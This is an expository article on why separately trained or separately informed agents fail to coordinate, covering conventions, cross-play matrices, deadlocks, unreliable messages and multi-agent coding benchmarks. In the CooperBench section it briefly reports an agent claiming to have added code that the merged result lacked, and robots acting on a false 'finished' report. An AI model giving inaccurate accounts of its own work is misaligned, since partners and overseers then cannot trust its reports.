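This result depends on the form of the doubt. Robot 2 expected 80% accuracy but found 75% no more plausible than 25%, which is a strange way to be uncertain. In *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, an earlier version of the same work, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) examined more natural forms. If plausibility falls with distance from the expected accuracy as quickly as in a bell curve, agreement returns as the doubt shrinks. If it falls slowly, as a power of that distance, some disagreement always remains between agents who expect different accuracies.

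The remaining difference in belief may be harmless, though. If plausibility is inversely proportional to the square of the distance from 80%, robot 2 finds 75% about 121 times as plausible as 25%, because 75% is 5 points away and 25% is 55. Robot 2 then ends up assigning a probability of 0.97 to slipping, and both robots step back.

The disagreement can also take time to appear. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that if the doubt is small enough, the agents' beliefs come close together and stay close for a long time before they separate. In a version of the example where the agents knew the probabilities to about three decimal places, expected disagreement began to grow rapidly only after about 30 observations. Two robots that receive a few reports during one lift may never reach that point, but a fleet that learns from months of shared logs could.

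The 2006 version also examines how the beliefs affect actions, using a game in which two players have identical payoffs. The world is in state 1 or state 0, and each player chooses action A or B. Each earns 2 if both choose A in state 1, and 1 if both choose B in state 0. They earn nothing if both choose A in state 0 or both choose B in state 1. If they choose different actions, each earns 0.5 in either state.

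Suppose both players give state 1 a probability of 0.6. If they act immediately, both choose A and expect 1.2. If they can first watch a long stream of signals whose accuracy they know, they learn the state and expect 1.6. But suppose they have slight doubts like the robots', weighted toward the possibility that the signals are usually wrong. A player who sees an unexpected frequency then concludes that the signals point the wrong way. Each player expects that one of them will become sure of state 1 and the other sure of state 0, so that they choose differently and earn 0.5. They would do better to act before the shared data arrives.

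### Acting on a public belief

Even when agents' private beliefs can't be made to match, the agents can all act on a public belief. A public belief is the set of probabilities that follows from common information alone, which consists of the messages everyone received, the actions everyone saw, and a prior and likelihoods that the designers fixed in advance. Each robot keeps its private belief but also calculates the public one, using only inputs that both robots have. Because they use the same inputs and the same arithmetic, they get the same number, so both results fall on the same side of any threshold.

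In the pressure sensor example, the public belief after the report is 0.5. Both robots step back and earn 10, although robot 2's private belief is that the load is probably secure. Ignoring that private belief doesn't lower the team's payoff here, because any matching pair of moves earns 10 in the simple payoff table. If lifting a secure load earned more than stepping back from it, the team would lose some payoff by ignoring robot 2's sensor reading.

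The common-information approach from control theory can recover part of that loss. It uses a hypothetical coordinator who sees only what both robots see. The coordinator chooses prescriptions rather than actions. A prescription is a rule for what a robot should do given each private reading it might have. For example, the coordinator might tell robot 2 to tighten its grip if its reading was loose and hold still if it was firm, while robot 1 watches. Robot 2 then uses its private reading, and its action reveals the reading to robot 1.

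The coordinator doesn't have to exist. If both robots know how it would choose, including how it would break ties, each can work out the coordinator's prescriptions alone. The team's problem becomes a decision problem for a single agent, with the public belief in place of the unseen state. Solving it requires a lot of computation because the number of prescriptions grows exponentially with the number of possible readings. A robot with two moves and ten possible readings has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible prescriptions.

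After robot 2 acts, both robots update the public belief by Bayes' rule:

P(s | c, a) ∝ P(s | c) · Σₒ P(o | s) · π(a | o, c)

Here *s* is the state of the load, *c* is the common information so far, *a* is robot 2's action, and the sum runs over the private readings *o* that robot 2 might have had. The last factor, π(a | o, c), is robot 2's policy, the probability that it takes this action after that reading, and robot 1 needs it to complete the calculation.

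Suppose robot 2 holds still. If robot 1 knows the prescription, it infers that the reading was firm, the public belief drops from 0.5 to 0.25, and both robots lift. But suppose robot 1 wrongly assumes that robot 2 tightens its grip only on a firm load, perhaps because squeezing a slipping load could make it shoot out of the robot's hands. Robot 1 then infers that the reading was loose, and its version of the public belief rises to 0.875. It steps back while robot 2 lifts.

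A belief is therefore public only if the joint policy is common knowledge. A designer who trains both robots can give each one a copy of the other's policy, but robots from competing manufacturers may not have access to each other's policies. It must also be common knowledge that both robots received the report.

The designers must also specify the likelihoods. If robot 1 used 0.2 for the chance of a report when the load is secure and robot 2 used 0.6, their supposedly public beliefs would again be 0.5 and 0.25. Any shared figure, even an inaccurate one, would make their beliefs match.

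## Why do agents with the same beliefs choose different actions?

Suppose an engineer trains two pairs of lifting robots separately. Both robots in the first pair learn to lift when the load shifts left, and both robots in the second learn to step back. Each pair earns 10 every time. If the engineer puts a robot from the first pair with one from the second, the team earns 0, even though both robots correctly believe the load has shifted left.

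If a robot's partner lifts with probability *q*, lifting earns 10*q* on average and stepping back earns 10(1 − *q*), regardless of the load's state. The task has two best joint policies, and neither is better under any belief about the load.

### Several equally good conventions

If each training run is equally likely to end in lifting or stepping back, robots from different runs match half the time and average 5. With *k* equally good and equally likely conventions, and a reward of 0 for a mismatch, the average is 10/*k*. If the conventions have unequal probabilities c₁, …, cₖ, the average is 10 × (c₁² + … + cₖ²). For example, if nine runs in ten end in lifting, robots from different runs average 10 × (0.81 + 0.01) = 8.2.

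In a complex task, *k* can be large. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) point out in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that swapping the colours in Hanabi leaves the game unchanged. There are 5! = 120 ways to rearrange the five colours, so a convention that gives each colour hint its own meaning has 120 equally good versions. Language models face the same problem in a game from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), where switching on a light could equally well mean "cat" or "dog".

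Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, observed such a spread in a simulated task where two agents must meet at one of four equally valid landmarks. Both agents see everything, so they can't disagree about the state. The researchers trained 20 policies from different random seeds (numbers that fix a run's chance events) and paired each policy with itself for 20 episodes. Thirteen policies always met at the same landmark, and each of the other seven met at one landmark at least 65% of the time. The most common meeting place was West for seven policies, South for six, East for four and North for three. If every policy always went to its most common landmark, 45 of the 190 possible pairs of different policies would meet, or about 24%. This is close to the 25% expected if the four conventions were equally likely.

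### How a training run settles on one

These policies came from self-play, in which agents learn only with partners that are learning alongside them, often copies of themselves. The robots' table shows how self-play turns a small accident into a fixed habit. Let the leader lift with probability *p* and the follower with probability *q*, and let each robot repeatedly adjust its own probability in whichever direction raises the expected payoff. The payoff changes with *p* at a rate of 10(2*q* − 1), the difference between what lifting and stepping back earn the leader, and with *q* at a rate of 10(2*p* − 1). With a step size of 0.01, the updates are

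p ← p + 0.2(q − 0.5)

q ← q + 0.2(p − 0.5)

where both right-hand sides use the old values, and the probabilities stop at 0 and 1. The leader moves toward lifting if the follower lifts more than half the time, and the follower responds to the leader in the same way. Suppose chance starts them at 0.52 and 0.49.

| Updates | Leader lifts | Follower lifts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.533 | 0.529 |
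| 20 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 26 | 1 | 1 |

Each update shrinks the difference between the robots by a fifth and increases their combined preference for lifting, *p* + *q* − 1, by a fifth. The follower began with a slight preference for stepping back but lost it because the leader's preference for lifting was stronger. If they had started at 0.48 and 0.51, both would have ended up always stepping back. In real training, chance also affects which actions the agents try, as it did for Claus and Boutilier's simple learners.

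This process rewards a robot only for working well with its own partner. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a small game where this leads to poor results. The game has three unnamed actions, which could stand for the following moves.

| | Lift | Step back | Set the load down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lift** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
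| **Step back** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Set the load down** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A robot that sets the load down earns 1 with any partner. But a pair that maximises its own return will lift together or step back together, because either choice earns 2. If half of a large population lifts and the other half steps back, robots paired across different runs earn 0 on average, less than the 1 each would have earned by setting the load down.

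### Caution, physics, timing and roles

Agents can also settle on different thresholds for action. In the earlier examples, both robots stepped back if they put the probability that the load was slipping above 0.4. A pair that uses 0.6 also earns 10 every time, so the payoff table gives no reason to prefer 0.4. If a robot with a threshold of 0.4 is paired with one that uses 0.6 and both believe the probability is 0.5, the first steps back and the second lifts. If their shared belief is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, they fail in 20% of lifts. An engineer could easily miss this in a short test, because the robots coordinate the other 80% of the time.

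The robot trained in the slippery simulator may avoid stepping back whatever it believes about the load. If the floor never varied during training, the robot only had to learn that stepping back earns little reward, and a message about the load won't change that. It did not need to learn to treat the floor's slipperiness as uncertain, so the difference in action need not come from a different belief about floors.

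Timing matters when robots hold the same object because each robot's movements immediately affect the others. In *Heave-Ho* (2026), a study of humanoid robots that carry things together, a late lift tilts the object, and a robot that steps alone pulls its partner off balance. *Robots that Collaborate* (2026) reports timing failures in pairs of real robots on four household tasks, including spreading a tablecloth and carrying a painting. When the robots learned from demonstrations separately, they often mastered their own movements but failed together because their timings were incompatible.

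Agents can also acquire fixed roles. Teiletche and colleagues used Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where two chefs cook onion soup in a pot, dish it up and serve it. Both chefs see the whole kitchen. Policies trained through self-play spent about 80% of their recorded actions fetching onions and putting them in the pot. New agents trained with these policies as partners specialised in dishing up and serving. These new agents earned 242 on average with a partner that filled and started the pot, although results varied widely between runs. They earned 0 with a partner that only dished up and served, because neither chef put any onions in the pot.

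### The cross-play matrix

To find out whether separately trained agents are compatible, researchers test them in every combination. Suppose they run the same training method *S* times, and run *i* produces a first player πᵢ¹ and a second player πᵢ². Wolski and colleagues define the cross-play matrix as the table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is

Xᵢⱼ = J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²),

the return when the first player comes from run *i* and the second from run *j*. The diagonal entries are self-play scores, from partners that trained together. All the others are cross-play scores, from partners that did not. Three numbers summarise the matrix:

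average self-play = (1/S) Σᵢ Xᵢᵢ

average cross-play = (1/[S(S − 1)]) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Xᵢⱼ

gap = average self-play − average cross-play

Suppose four runs produce two pairs of robots that lift and two that step back.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1 (lift)** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Run 2 (lift)** | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Run 3 (step back)** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Run 4 (step back)** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

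The average self-play score is 10. Four of the 12 entries off the diagonal are 10 and the rest are 0, so the average cross-play score is 3.3 and the gap is 6.7. No mixed pair scores 3.3, since each either succeeds or fails completely.

Small samples can mislead because all four runs have a 1/8 chance of settling on the same convention, which would make the gap 0 even though the method produces incompatible robots half the time. Wolski and colleagues found that real cross-play scores also cluster around several values, so researchers need enough runs to catch every cluster. Agents that play badly with everyone can also produce a low cross-play score, so Wolski and colleagues discarded versions of their training program whose agents scored poorly even in self-play.

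The matrix can also show which agents share a convention. Runs 1 and 2 have identical rows because they get the same results with every partner. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) groups policies with similar rows into conventions. It notes that two agents with the same convention may still be incompatible if the task requires distinct roles. For example, two chefs who both only serve soup would have similar rows but couldn't do the task together.

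A gap shows that agents relied on conventions, but not which ones. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured conventions in Hanabi more directly. For each card played, they calculated the probability that the play would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. In 425 games between people on a website whose community teaches a system of conventions, plays failed 26 percentage points less often than this calculation predicted. Fukushima and Puphal also blocked trained agents from making certain kinds of convention-based plays. Blocking one kind lowered the score only slightly, because the agents partly made up for it in other situations. Blocking several at once lowered the score by 1.84 points, more than the 0.77 points lost in total when each was blocked separately.

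### What happened in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues' 2020 paper gave an early demonstration of the gap. They trained 12 agents with the Simplified Action Decoder, then the leading learning method for Hanabi, using four network designs and three seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play, where they played with agents they hadn't trained with. Another 12 agents also learned to predict whether each of their own cards was playable, safe to discard or unknown. They averaged 24.09 in self-play and 17.65 in cross-play. The two groups' self-play scores were almost equal, so those scores alone could not have predicted the large difference in cross-play.

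One agent can strongly affect these averages. When the researchers left out the worst agent in the second group, the group's cross-play average rose to 21.09. Differences in network design may also have contributed to the gap. A published self-play agent, which the researchers picked for its cross-play results, averaged 20.99 with partners that differed only in their seed, but 9.15 with 20 members of a board game club. The club members were not experts, which may explain part of the drop, but good results with partners trained the same way did not guarantee good results with people.

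Forkel and colleagues found the same problem with independent PPO, a standard algorithm in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment. In cross-play, every player came from a different training run.

| Players | Average self-play | Average cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 |

Larger teams do worse, possibly because more players have to match by chance. If there are *k* equally likely conventions and all *n* players must follow the same one, players from separate runs succeed with probability 1/*k*ⁿ⁻¹. With two conventions, that is 1/2 for two players but only 1/16 for five. Hanabi is more complicated, and its partial mismatches can hurt a team more or less than this calculation suggests.

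Self-play does not have to produce such a gap. When Forkel and colleagues gave the two-player agents a larger bonus for acting randomly during training, cross-play scores rose to 24.45 and the self-play score stayed at 24.48.

Some of the Hanabi failures arise because the agents interpret a hint differently. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that hinted at the fifth colour to make its partner discard its first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second. The agents disagreed about what the hint meant as well as what to do. The landmark and kitchen tasks are clearer evidence of differences in action alone, because both agents see the whole situation and neither has to interpret a hint.

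### Why separately trained cars got along

Separate training runs can produce compatible agents. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy to imitate human drivers in Boston, then adapted it to a simulated Singapore through self-play (*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*). Each car received a reward for reaching its goal and a penalty for colliding or leaving the road. The cars had separate rewards, but a collision penalized both cars involved.

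The researchers repeated the adaptation with five seeds and tested every pairing at 19 stages of training. At the most successful stage, cars reached their goals 94.3% of the time, whether they drove with cars from their own run or from other runs. The two averages differed by at most 0.3 percentage points at any stage, and by at most half a percentage point in two other transfers between cities.

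Wang and colleagues credit the policy that all five runs started from and a penalty for moving too far from it. The robots' updates show how a common start can have this effect. If both robots start every run lifting 60% of the time, *p* + *q* − 1 starts at 0.2. A chance difference of one or two hundredths can't change its sign, so every run ends in lifting. The imitation policy may have similarly given the cars a shared bias toward human habits of merging and giving way.

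The cars may also have had little to coordinate. Half of the test scenes contained three vehicles or fewer, and each scene lasted nine seconds. Before adapting to Singapore, the cars left the road in 36% of attempts and collided in 3.9%. Success therefore depended mostly on staying on unfamiliar roads, which a car can do regardless of the conventions other cars follow.

Another test suggests that the cars did rely on one another to some extent. When every other vehicle replayed a recorded human journey, the trained car reached its goal less often. Wang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to merge and yield in ways that depended on the others reciprocating. But a replayed car can't react to anyone, so even a driver with ordinary habits might struggle. A more decisive test would be cross-play between cars that learned from scratch, without the human starting point. The researchers trained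 such cars, which reached their goals about 99% of the time in self-play, but ran cross-play tests only on cars that shared the starting policy.

### Identical policies can block each other

Installing the same policy on every robot prevents mismatches in the lifting task, where both robots must do the same thing, but it can fail when they must do different things. Suppose two robots meet head-on in the north lane of a two-lane corridor, and both follow the rule "if another robot blocks your lane, switch lanes". They both move to the south lane, where they block each other again, and then both move back. They never get past each other because their situations always mirror each other and their rule involves no chance.

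A payoff table for a single step makes the difference from the lifting task clear.

| | Robot B switches | Robot B stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot A switches** | 0 | 10 |
| **Robot A stays** | 10 | 0 |

If both robots switch with the same probability *p*, their expected payoff is 10 × 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 0 if they always switch or always stay, and at most 5, when *p* is 1/2. Two robots with different policies can earn 10 on the first step if one always switches and the other always stays. Identical robots that flip a coin at each step eventually get past each other. The chance that they are still stuck after *n* steps is 1/2ⁿ, which is less than one in a thousand after ten steps.

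Robotics researchers have studied similar deadlocks. *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem* (2019) uses the term "reciprocal dance" for a deadlock in which agents keep making evasive moves because their models of the interaction are incompatible. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) includes a proof that two robots can stop just before colliding, with neither at its goal. Breaking the symmetry between the robots can prevent this. The robots in *LIVEPOINT* (2025) check how symmetrical their situation is before each movement and slightly change speed if a deadlock looks likely.

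Robots with identical policies can also pass each other in the corridor if the policy uses a difference in what they observe. Under the rule "if blocked, move to the lane on your own right", the eastbound robot moves to the south lane and the westbound robot stays in the north lane. A designer can also create such a difference. Sriraman and colleagues note that randomly assigning each agent a role lets agents with the same policy act differently in different roles.

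Sharing a policy can also help less directly. *CHORUS* (2026) compared robots that shared one neural network, trained on every robot's view, with robots that each had a network trained only on their own view. Both groups did about equally well when the task required movements close to those in training. But when one robot held out a book in a new position, its separately trained partner tended to reach for the usual place. The shared network reacted better to the teammate, plausibly because it had also learned from the teammate's side of the task.

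A team needs compatible policies, but they don't have to be identical. Sriraman and colleagues define compatibility by return alone, so two policies are compatible if they earn a high joint return when paired. Unlike sameness, compatibility isn't transitive, so two policies that are each compatible with a third may be incompatible with each other. For example, a robot that can wait for its partner's first movement and copy it is compatible both with robots that lift and with robots that step back, although those are incompatible with each other. In the landmark task, agents that Teiletche and colleagues trained with self-play partners earned the full 2 points with a scripted partner that chose the landmark closest to its teammate. They averaged 0.8 points with a scripted partner that always went to the landmark farthest from itself.

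The robots in *Heave-Ho* all run the same low-level policy, but a person can replace one of them and help carry a box through a narrow door or up a flight of stairs. The person doesn't run that policy, but a spoken command lets both partners start each movement together.

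## Can agents repair the mismatch by communicating more?

A spoken "lift now" helps a person and a robot carry a box because the partner learns from it what to do and when. In the failed lift, the leader's message described only the load, which both robots already agreed about. Repeating that report or adding detail would have changed nothing, but a message about what to do and when might have saved the lift.

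### What a message can contain

Suppose again that the leader's policy is to lift after a leftward shift and the follower's is to step back. The leader can send one message before they move.

| Content | Example | Mismatch it can remove | How the lift can still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State report** | "The load has shifted left." | The robots have observed different things. | The follower agrees and steps back. |
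| **Intended action** | "I am about to lift." | The follower expects the wrong action from the leader. | The leader changes its plan, or the follower's policy ignores announcements. |
| **Request** | "Please lift." | The follower would otherwise choose a different action. | The follower cannot comply and does not reply. |
| **Commitment** | "I will lift, whatever happens." | The follower doubts that the leader will keep to its plan. | The leader breaks its word. |
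| **Policy description** | "I lift after a left shift and step back after a right shift." | The follower mispredicts the leader in many situations. | Both robots adapt to each other at once. |

If the leader announces a lift, the follower's best response is to lift too, as long as it thinks the announcement is more likely true than false. But the follower may not work out its best response. If its training partners never announced anything, it may have learned a fixed reaction to leftward shifts, so it could understand the announcement and still step back.

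When an agent makes a request, the follower need not work out which action fits. In the corridor, a robot told "please switch" doesn't have to infer that it should switch, as it would if told "I will stay in this lane."

Announcements and commitments differ when new information arrives. Suppose the leader feels the load start to slip in 20% of lifts, just after announcing that it will lift. If it steps back in those cases while the follower lifts, the team averages 8. If it is committed to lifting, the team averages 10. But if lifting a slipping load together had a payoff of −30, the commitment would average only 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, less than the 8 from stepping back.

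A single message describing a robot's policy, sent before the work begins, can prevent many mismatches. The description can be very long, however, because each additional yes-or-no reading a robot remembers doubles the number of histories to cover. It also does not specify who should adapt. If the robots exchange descriptions and each adopts the other's rule, the leader steps back, the follower lifts, and the team gets 0 again. The same problem can occur when both robots make announcements simultaneously, so they also need a rule such as "the follower adapts".

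### When a message may not arrive

All of this assumes that messages get through. In the coordinated attack problem, two generals in separate camps can win only if they attack together. They communicate by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes to attack at dawn but can't know whether the proposal arrived. The second sends a confirmation but can't know whether that arrived either.

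No plan that depends on these messages can guarantee that neither general attacks alone. The proof runs as follows.

1. Suppose such a plan exists. Among the cases in which the generals attack, take the one with the fewest delivered messages.
2. Whoever sent the last of those messages can't tell whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it hadn't.
3. The other general must then attack without it too, because the plan never lets anyone attack alone.
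4. The generals would therefore attack after one fewer message, which contradicts step 1. The only way out is a plan under which they attack without any messages at all.

Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge. When the proposal arrives, the second general knows the plan, and when the confirmation arrives, the first general knows that the second knows it. Common knowledge requires infinitely many of these levels, so no finite number of messages can produce it.

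Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, turned this problem into a game with probabilities. In a version for the robots with simplified payoffs, the load is stuck to the floor with probability 0.51 and free with probability 0.49, the same probabilities as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. Only the leader can tell which. Each robot lifts or waits, and for now each has its own payoff. A robot that waits gets 0. A robot that lifts gets 10 if the load is free and the other robot also lifts, and loses 20 otherwise.

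If the load is free, the leader's radio sends a message. Each radio automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. The channel loses each message with probability 0.1, and the first loss ends the exchange. Each robot sees only how many messages its own radio has sent.

1. A follower that has received nothing thinks the load is probably stuck. That has a probability of 0.51, while a free load and a lost message have a joint probability of 0.49 × 0.1 = 0.049. The follower waits.
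2. A leader that has sent one message and received no confirmation considers two explanations. Either the channel lost the message (probability 0.1), or the message arrived and the channel lost the confirmation (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The first has a probability of 0.1/0.19, or about 0.526, and in that case the follower is waiting. Lifting earns the leader at most 0.474 × 10 − 0.526 × 20, or about −5.8, so the leader waits too.
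3. A follower that has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more faces the same odds. Its confirmation probably never arrived, in which case the leader is waiting, as in step 2. The follower waits.
4. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages.

The robots never lift, even if the load is free and their radios have exchanged a hundred messages. A more reliable channel doesn't help unless it is perfect. When a message goes unanswered, it is always more likely that the message was lost than that the answer was, because an answer can be lost only if the message arrived. If the channel loses messages with probability ε, the chance that the unanswered message was lost is 1/(2 − ε), which is above 1/2 for any positive ε. *Faulty Communication* found that Rubinstein's conclusion also holds with more realistic timing, and for larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all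 at once.

This failure comes from the unreliable channel rather than from policy heterogeneity. Robots in the electronic mail game can wait forever even if they follow the same reasoning and know each other's policies completely. A perfect channel would allow them to coordinate, whereas the original lifting robots failed despite having one.

### When approximate agreement is enough

A team can avoid this problem because its members share their losses. Suppose the team earns 10 if both robots lift a free load, and loses 20 if only one lifts or if either lifts a stuck load. The designers tell the leader to lift whenever the load is free and the follower to lift whenever a message arrives. With a free load, the team averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, compared with 0 if both always wait. A leader that gets no confirmation can no longer protect itself by waiting, because the follower may then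 lift alone and the whole team would lose 20.

If the leader waits for a confirmation before lifting, the follower lifts alone whenever that confirmation is lost, and the team's average payoff falls to 0.81 × 10 − 0.09 × 20 = 6.3. Each further confirmation required reduces the payoff by another 10%. The team does better if the leader sends its first message three times without waiting for an answer. If the losses are independent, all three copies fail only once in a thousand times, and the average payoff is 9.97.

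Approximate agreement is therefore enough if the team can tolerate an occasional mismatch. With these payoffs, acting on the message is better than waiting if the message arrives more than two-thirds of the time. If the penalty for lifting alone were 10,000 instead of 20, the message would have to arrive more than 99.9% of the time.

The robots still need to agree on how many messages are enough. If one manufacturer's leader lifts immediately and another's follower waits for a second confirmation, the leader will often lift before the follower is ready. Their communication rules are then another source of policy heterogeneity.

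### Coding agents that can talk freely

Language model agents can send any of the five kinds of content. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this ability helps them write software together. Each of the 652 tasks asks two agents to add different features to the same open-source program. Each agent sees only its own assignment and edits its own copy of the code, but both can send messages at any time. A merging program then combines their changes and runs the tests for both features. Software engineers wrote the features and checked that they could coexist, but the engineers' separate solutions conflicted in 77% of the tasks, so the agents usually had something to coordinate.

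For comparison, a single agent implemented both features alone.

| Model | Success alone | Success in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

These models date from 2025. Both members of a pair ran on the same model, so differences in training can't explain the losses. But the partners had different assignments, saw different code, and had to merge their work, which a single agent never has to do, so the gap between pairs and single agents measures the total effect of splitting the work. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

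Letting agents send messages did not raise their success rate. Across the five models, pairs succeeded in 17.6% of tasks without a message channel and 17.1% with one, even though some agents used up to a fifth of their steps to communicate. Messages did reduce conflicts between edits. When an agent included a plan in its first message, 29.4% of runs had such conflicts, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Agents that planned early may have differed in other ways, but the pattern held at seven of eight levels of task difficulty.

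Khatua and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing agreement about where to edit from agreement about what to build. In one task, both agents had to add an option to a function that groups items in a list. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words and agreed on which lines each would edit. One of the options, which controlled whether the function treated "CA" and "ca" as different, was supposed to be off by default. One agent wrote in a status message that it was on by default, and neither agent corrected the error.

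The researchers also read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause. In 42% the cause was expectation, meaning one agent clearly described its work and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. Commitment accounted for 32%. For example, one agent promised to add a check at particular lines and reported doing so, but the merged code did not contain it. Its partner could not inspect the first agent's copy of the code and had to trust the report. The remaining 26% were failures of communication, such as an agent asking which of two approaches its partner preferred and getting no answer.

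The expectation failures most resemble the failed lift, because the receiver got the information and its action still didn't fit. The label doesn't distinguish between receivers that disbelieved the message, lost track of it, or believed it and failed to use it. The three percentages represent only 21, 16 and 13 runs, so their order could easily change in a larger sample.

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes missing information from failure to act on it. In one test, agents had to adapt to a change that another agent was making. All the models failed every time without a planner to tell them about the change. When the planner told them, the frontier models adapted every time and a small model did so 60% of the time. The small model's failures came from stray edits and incomplete changes, even though it had the information it needed. In another test, a warning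 that arrived after the edit worked no better than no coordination.

Promises can also work better if software enforces them. In *Relic*, a system by Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), agents respond to repeated problems by proposing rules, such as requiring a second agent to review any change to shared code. Once the team adopts a rule, the software assigns the responsibilities and can block work that doesn't comply. In a test of rules from an earlier team, new agents scored 25.4% for correct program behaviour without the rules, 34.6% when they could read them, and 41.2% when the software also enforced them.

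Du and colleagues also ran *Relic* on CooperBench, after excluding 183 tasks they found to be broken. Pairs succeeded on 79.1% of the remaining 469. On 47 tasks where every system used Claude Opus 4.6, a single agent solved 26, an ordinary pair 13, and a pair with enforced rules 28. The lead over the single agent is too small to mean much, but with enforced rules the pair no longer did worse than the single agent. The broken tasks probably lowered all the original CooperBench scores. If neither single agents nor pairs could solve them, excluding them would not change the ratio of single-agent scores to pair scores.

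### Less conflict and less success

In theory, free and perfect communication makes a team's problem much easier, because agents that share every observation could act as if one planner saw everything and chose all their actions. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) cites results showing that, in the worst case, planning for separate agents takes time that grows doubly exponentially with the problem's size, while a single planner needs memory that grows only polynomially. But agents gain this advantage only if their reports are true and they all follow one joint plan.

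Dongre and Hakkani-Tür tested language models that controlled two simulated household robots, one four-legged and one humanoid. The robots started in different rooms, and each built its own map of the house. Only the humanoid could clean objects, fill them or switch them on, so the robots depended on each other for many tasks. In one condition, they couldn't exchange messages. In another, sending a message used up a turn, and in a third, it didn't. The results discussed here come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

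| | Task success | Conflict | Dialogue turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No messages** | 70.6% | 94.1% | 0 |
| **Messages cost a turn** | 52.9% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| **Free messages** | 41.2% | 22.4% | 13.4 |

Success also fell with two other models when sending a message used up a turn, by 37 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 5 for Mistral Large. All three models are several generations old. The paper gives the number of tasks as both 80 and 100, and a success rate of 70.6% is not possible with either number if each task ran once, so small differences are weak evidence.

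The researchers counted a conflict whenever both robots, deciding at the same moment, chose the same action on the same object. The silent robots did this almost every time but still finished most tasks. Duplicated effort may often have been harmless, because if both robots head for the same apple, one can still put it on the counter. Robots that divide the work avoid this waste but depend more on what their partner tells them.

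The robots' messages were often unreliable. Across the conditions with dialogue, 60–69% of the objects they mentioned were ones neither robot had seen yet, although some of these mentions were forecasts. In one episode, both robots believed a false report that they had finished, and the task failed completely. In another, they completed the whole task with dialogue, compared with a third of it without.

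Messages increased the overlap in the robots' knowledge of the house when the measure excluded mentions of unseen objects, but reduced it when the measure included them. Removing the penalty for sending messages didn't solve this problem, and the robots then often repeated nearly identical status reports.

### Predicting whether a message is needed

The agents in these experiments decided for themselves when to talk. Seo and colleagues propose that a sender predict what its partner will do before sending a message. Each agent models what its partner believes, how a given message would change that belief, and how the partner would then act.

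1. The leader detects the shift and predicts how the follower will act if it hears nothing.
2. If that action fits the leader's plan, the leader stays silent.
3. If it doesn't, the leader looks for a message that would change it, perhaps by adding "push up with me" to the report.
4. The follower treats silence as confirmation that its current picture is still right.

The agents also share an ontology, a common vocabulary of objects, events and the relations between them. They update it from time to time so that they don't gradually start drawing different conclusions from the same term. Their policies can remain different because the sender accounts for the difference.

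Such a message helps most when the leader is unsure what the follower will do, or when something limits the leader's own choices. Suppose sending it makes the follower certain to lift but lowers the payoff from 10 to 9. If the leader thinks the follower will lift with probability *q* without a message, the expected payoff from staying silent is 10*q* if the leader lifts and 10(1 − *q*) if it steps back. Sending is best only if *q* is between 0.1 and 0.9. If the leader is sure that the follower will step back, it can step back too, unless a wall or something else blocks it.

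The method fails if the prediction is wrong. A leader that estimates *q* at 0.95 will stay silent and lift. If the follower always steps back, the team gets 0, and the follower will have taken the silence to mean that all was well. Seo and colleagues suggest that agents learn these predictions through interaction, so they have little basis for predicting each other when they first meet.

Treating silence as information also brings back the problem of lost messages. Suppose the leader sends a message in 20 of 100 cases and the channel loses 2 of those messages. The follower then hears nothing in 82 cases, including the 2 in which the message was lost. Seo and colleagues propose adding periodic checks to limit this risk. The checks travel over the same channel, so they can make an undetected loss rare but can't create common knowledge.

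In simulations, Seo and colleagues compared their method with classical communication, which sends all the raw data, and with semantic communication, which sends the meaning whenever it changes.

| | Classical | Semantic | Reasoning-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action agreement** | 42% | 68% | 94% |
| **Communication overhead, relative to semantic** | 180% | 100% | 58% |

The reasoning-aware system succeeded 92% of the time. When the agents came from simulators with different physics, its success rate stayed above 90%, while the rates of the other two systems fell below 50%. That test is the most relevant to policy heterogeneity because the agents responded to the same observations with conflicting actions.

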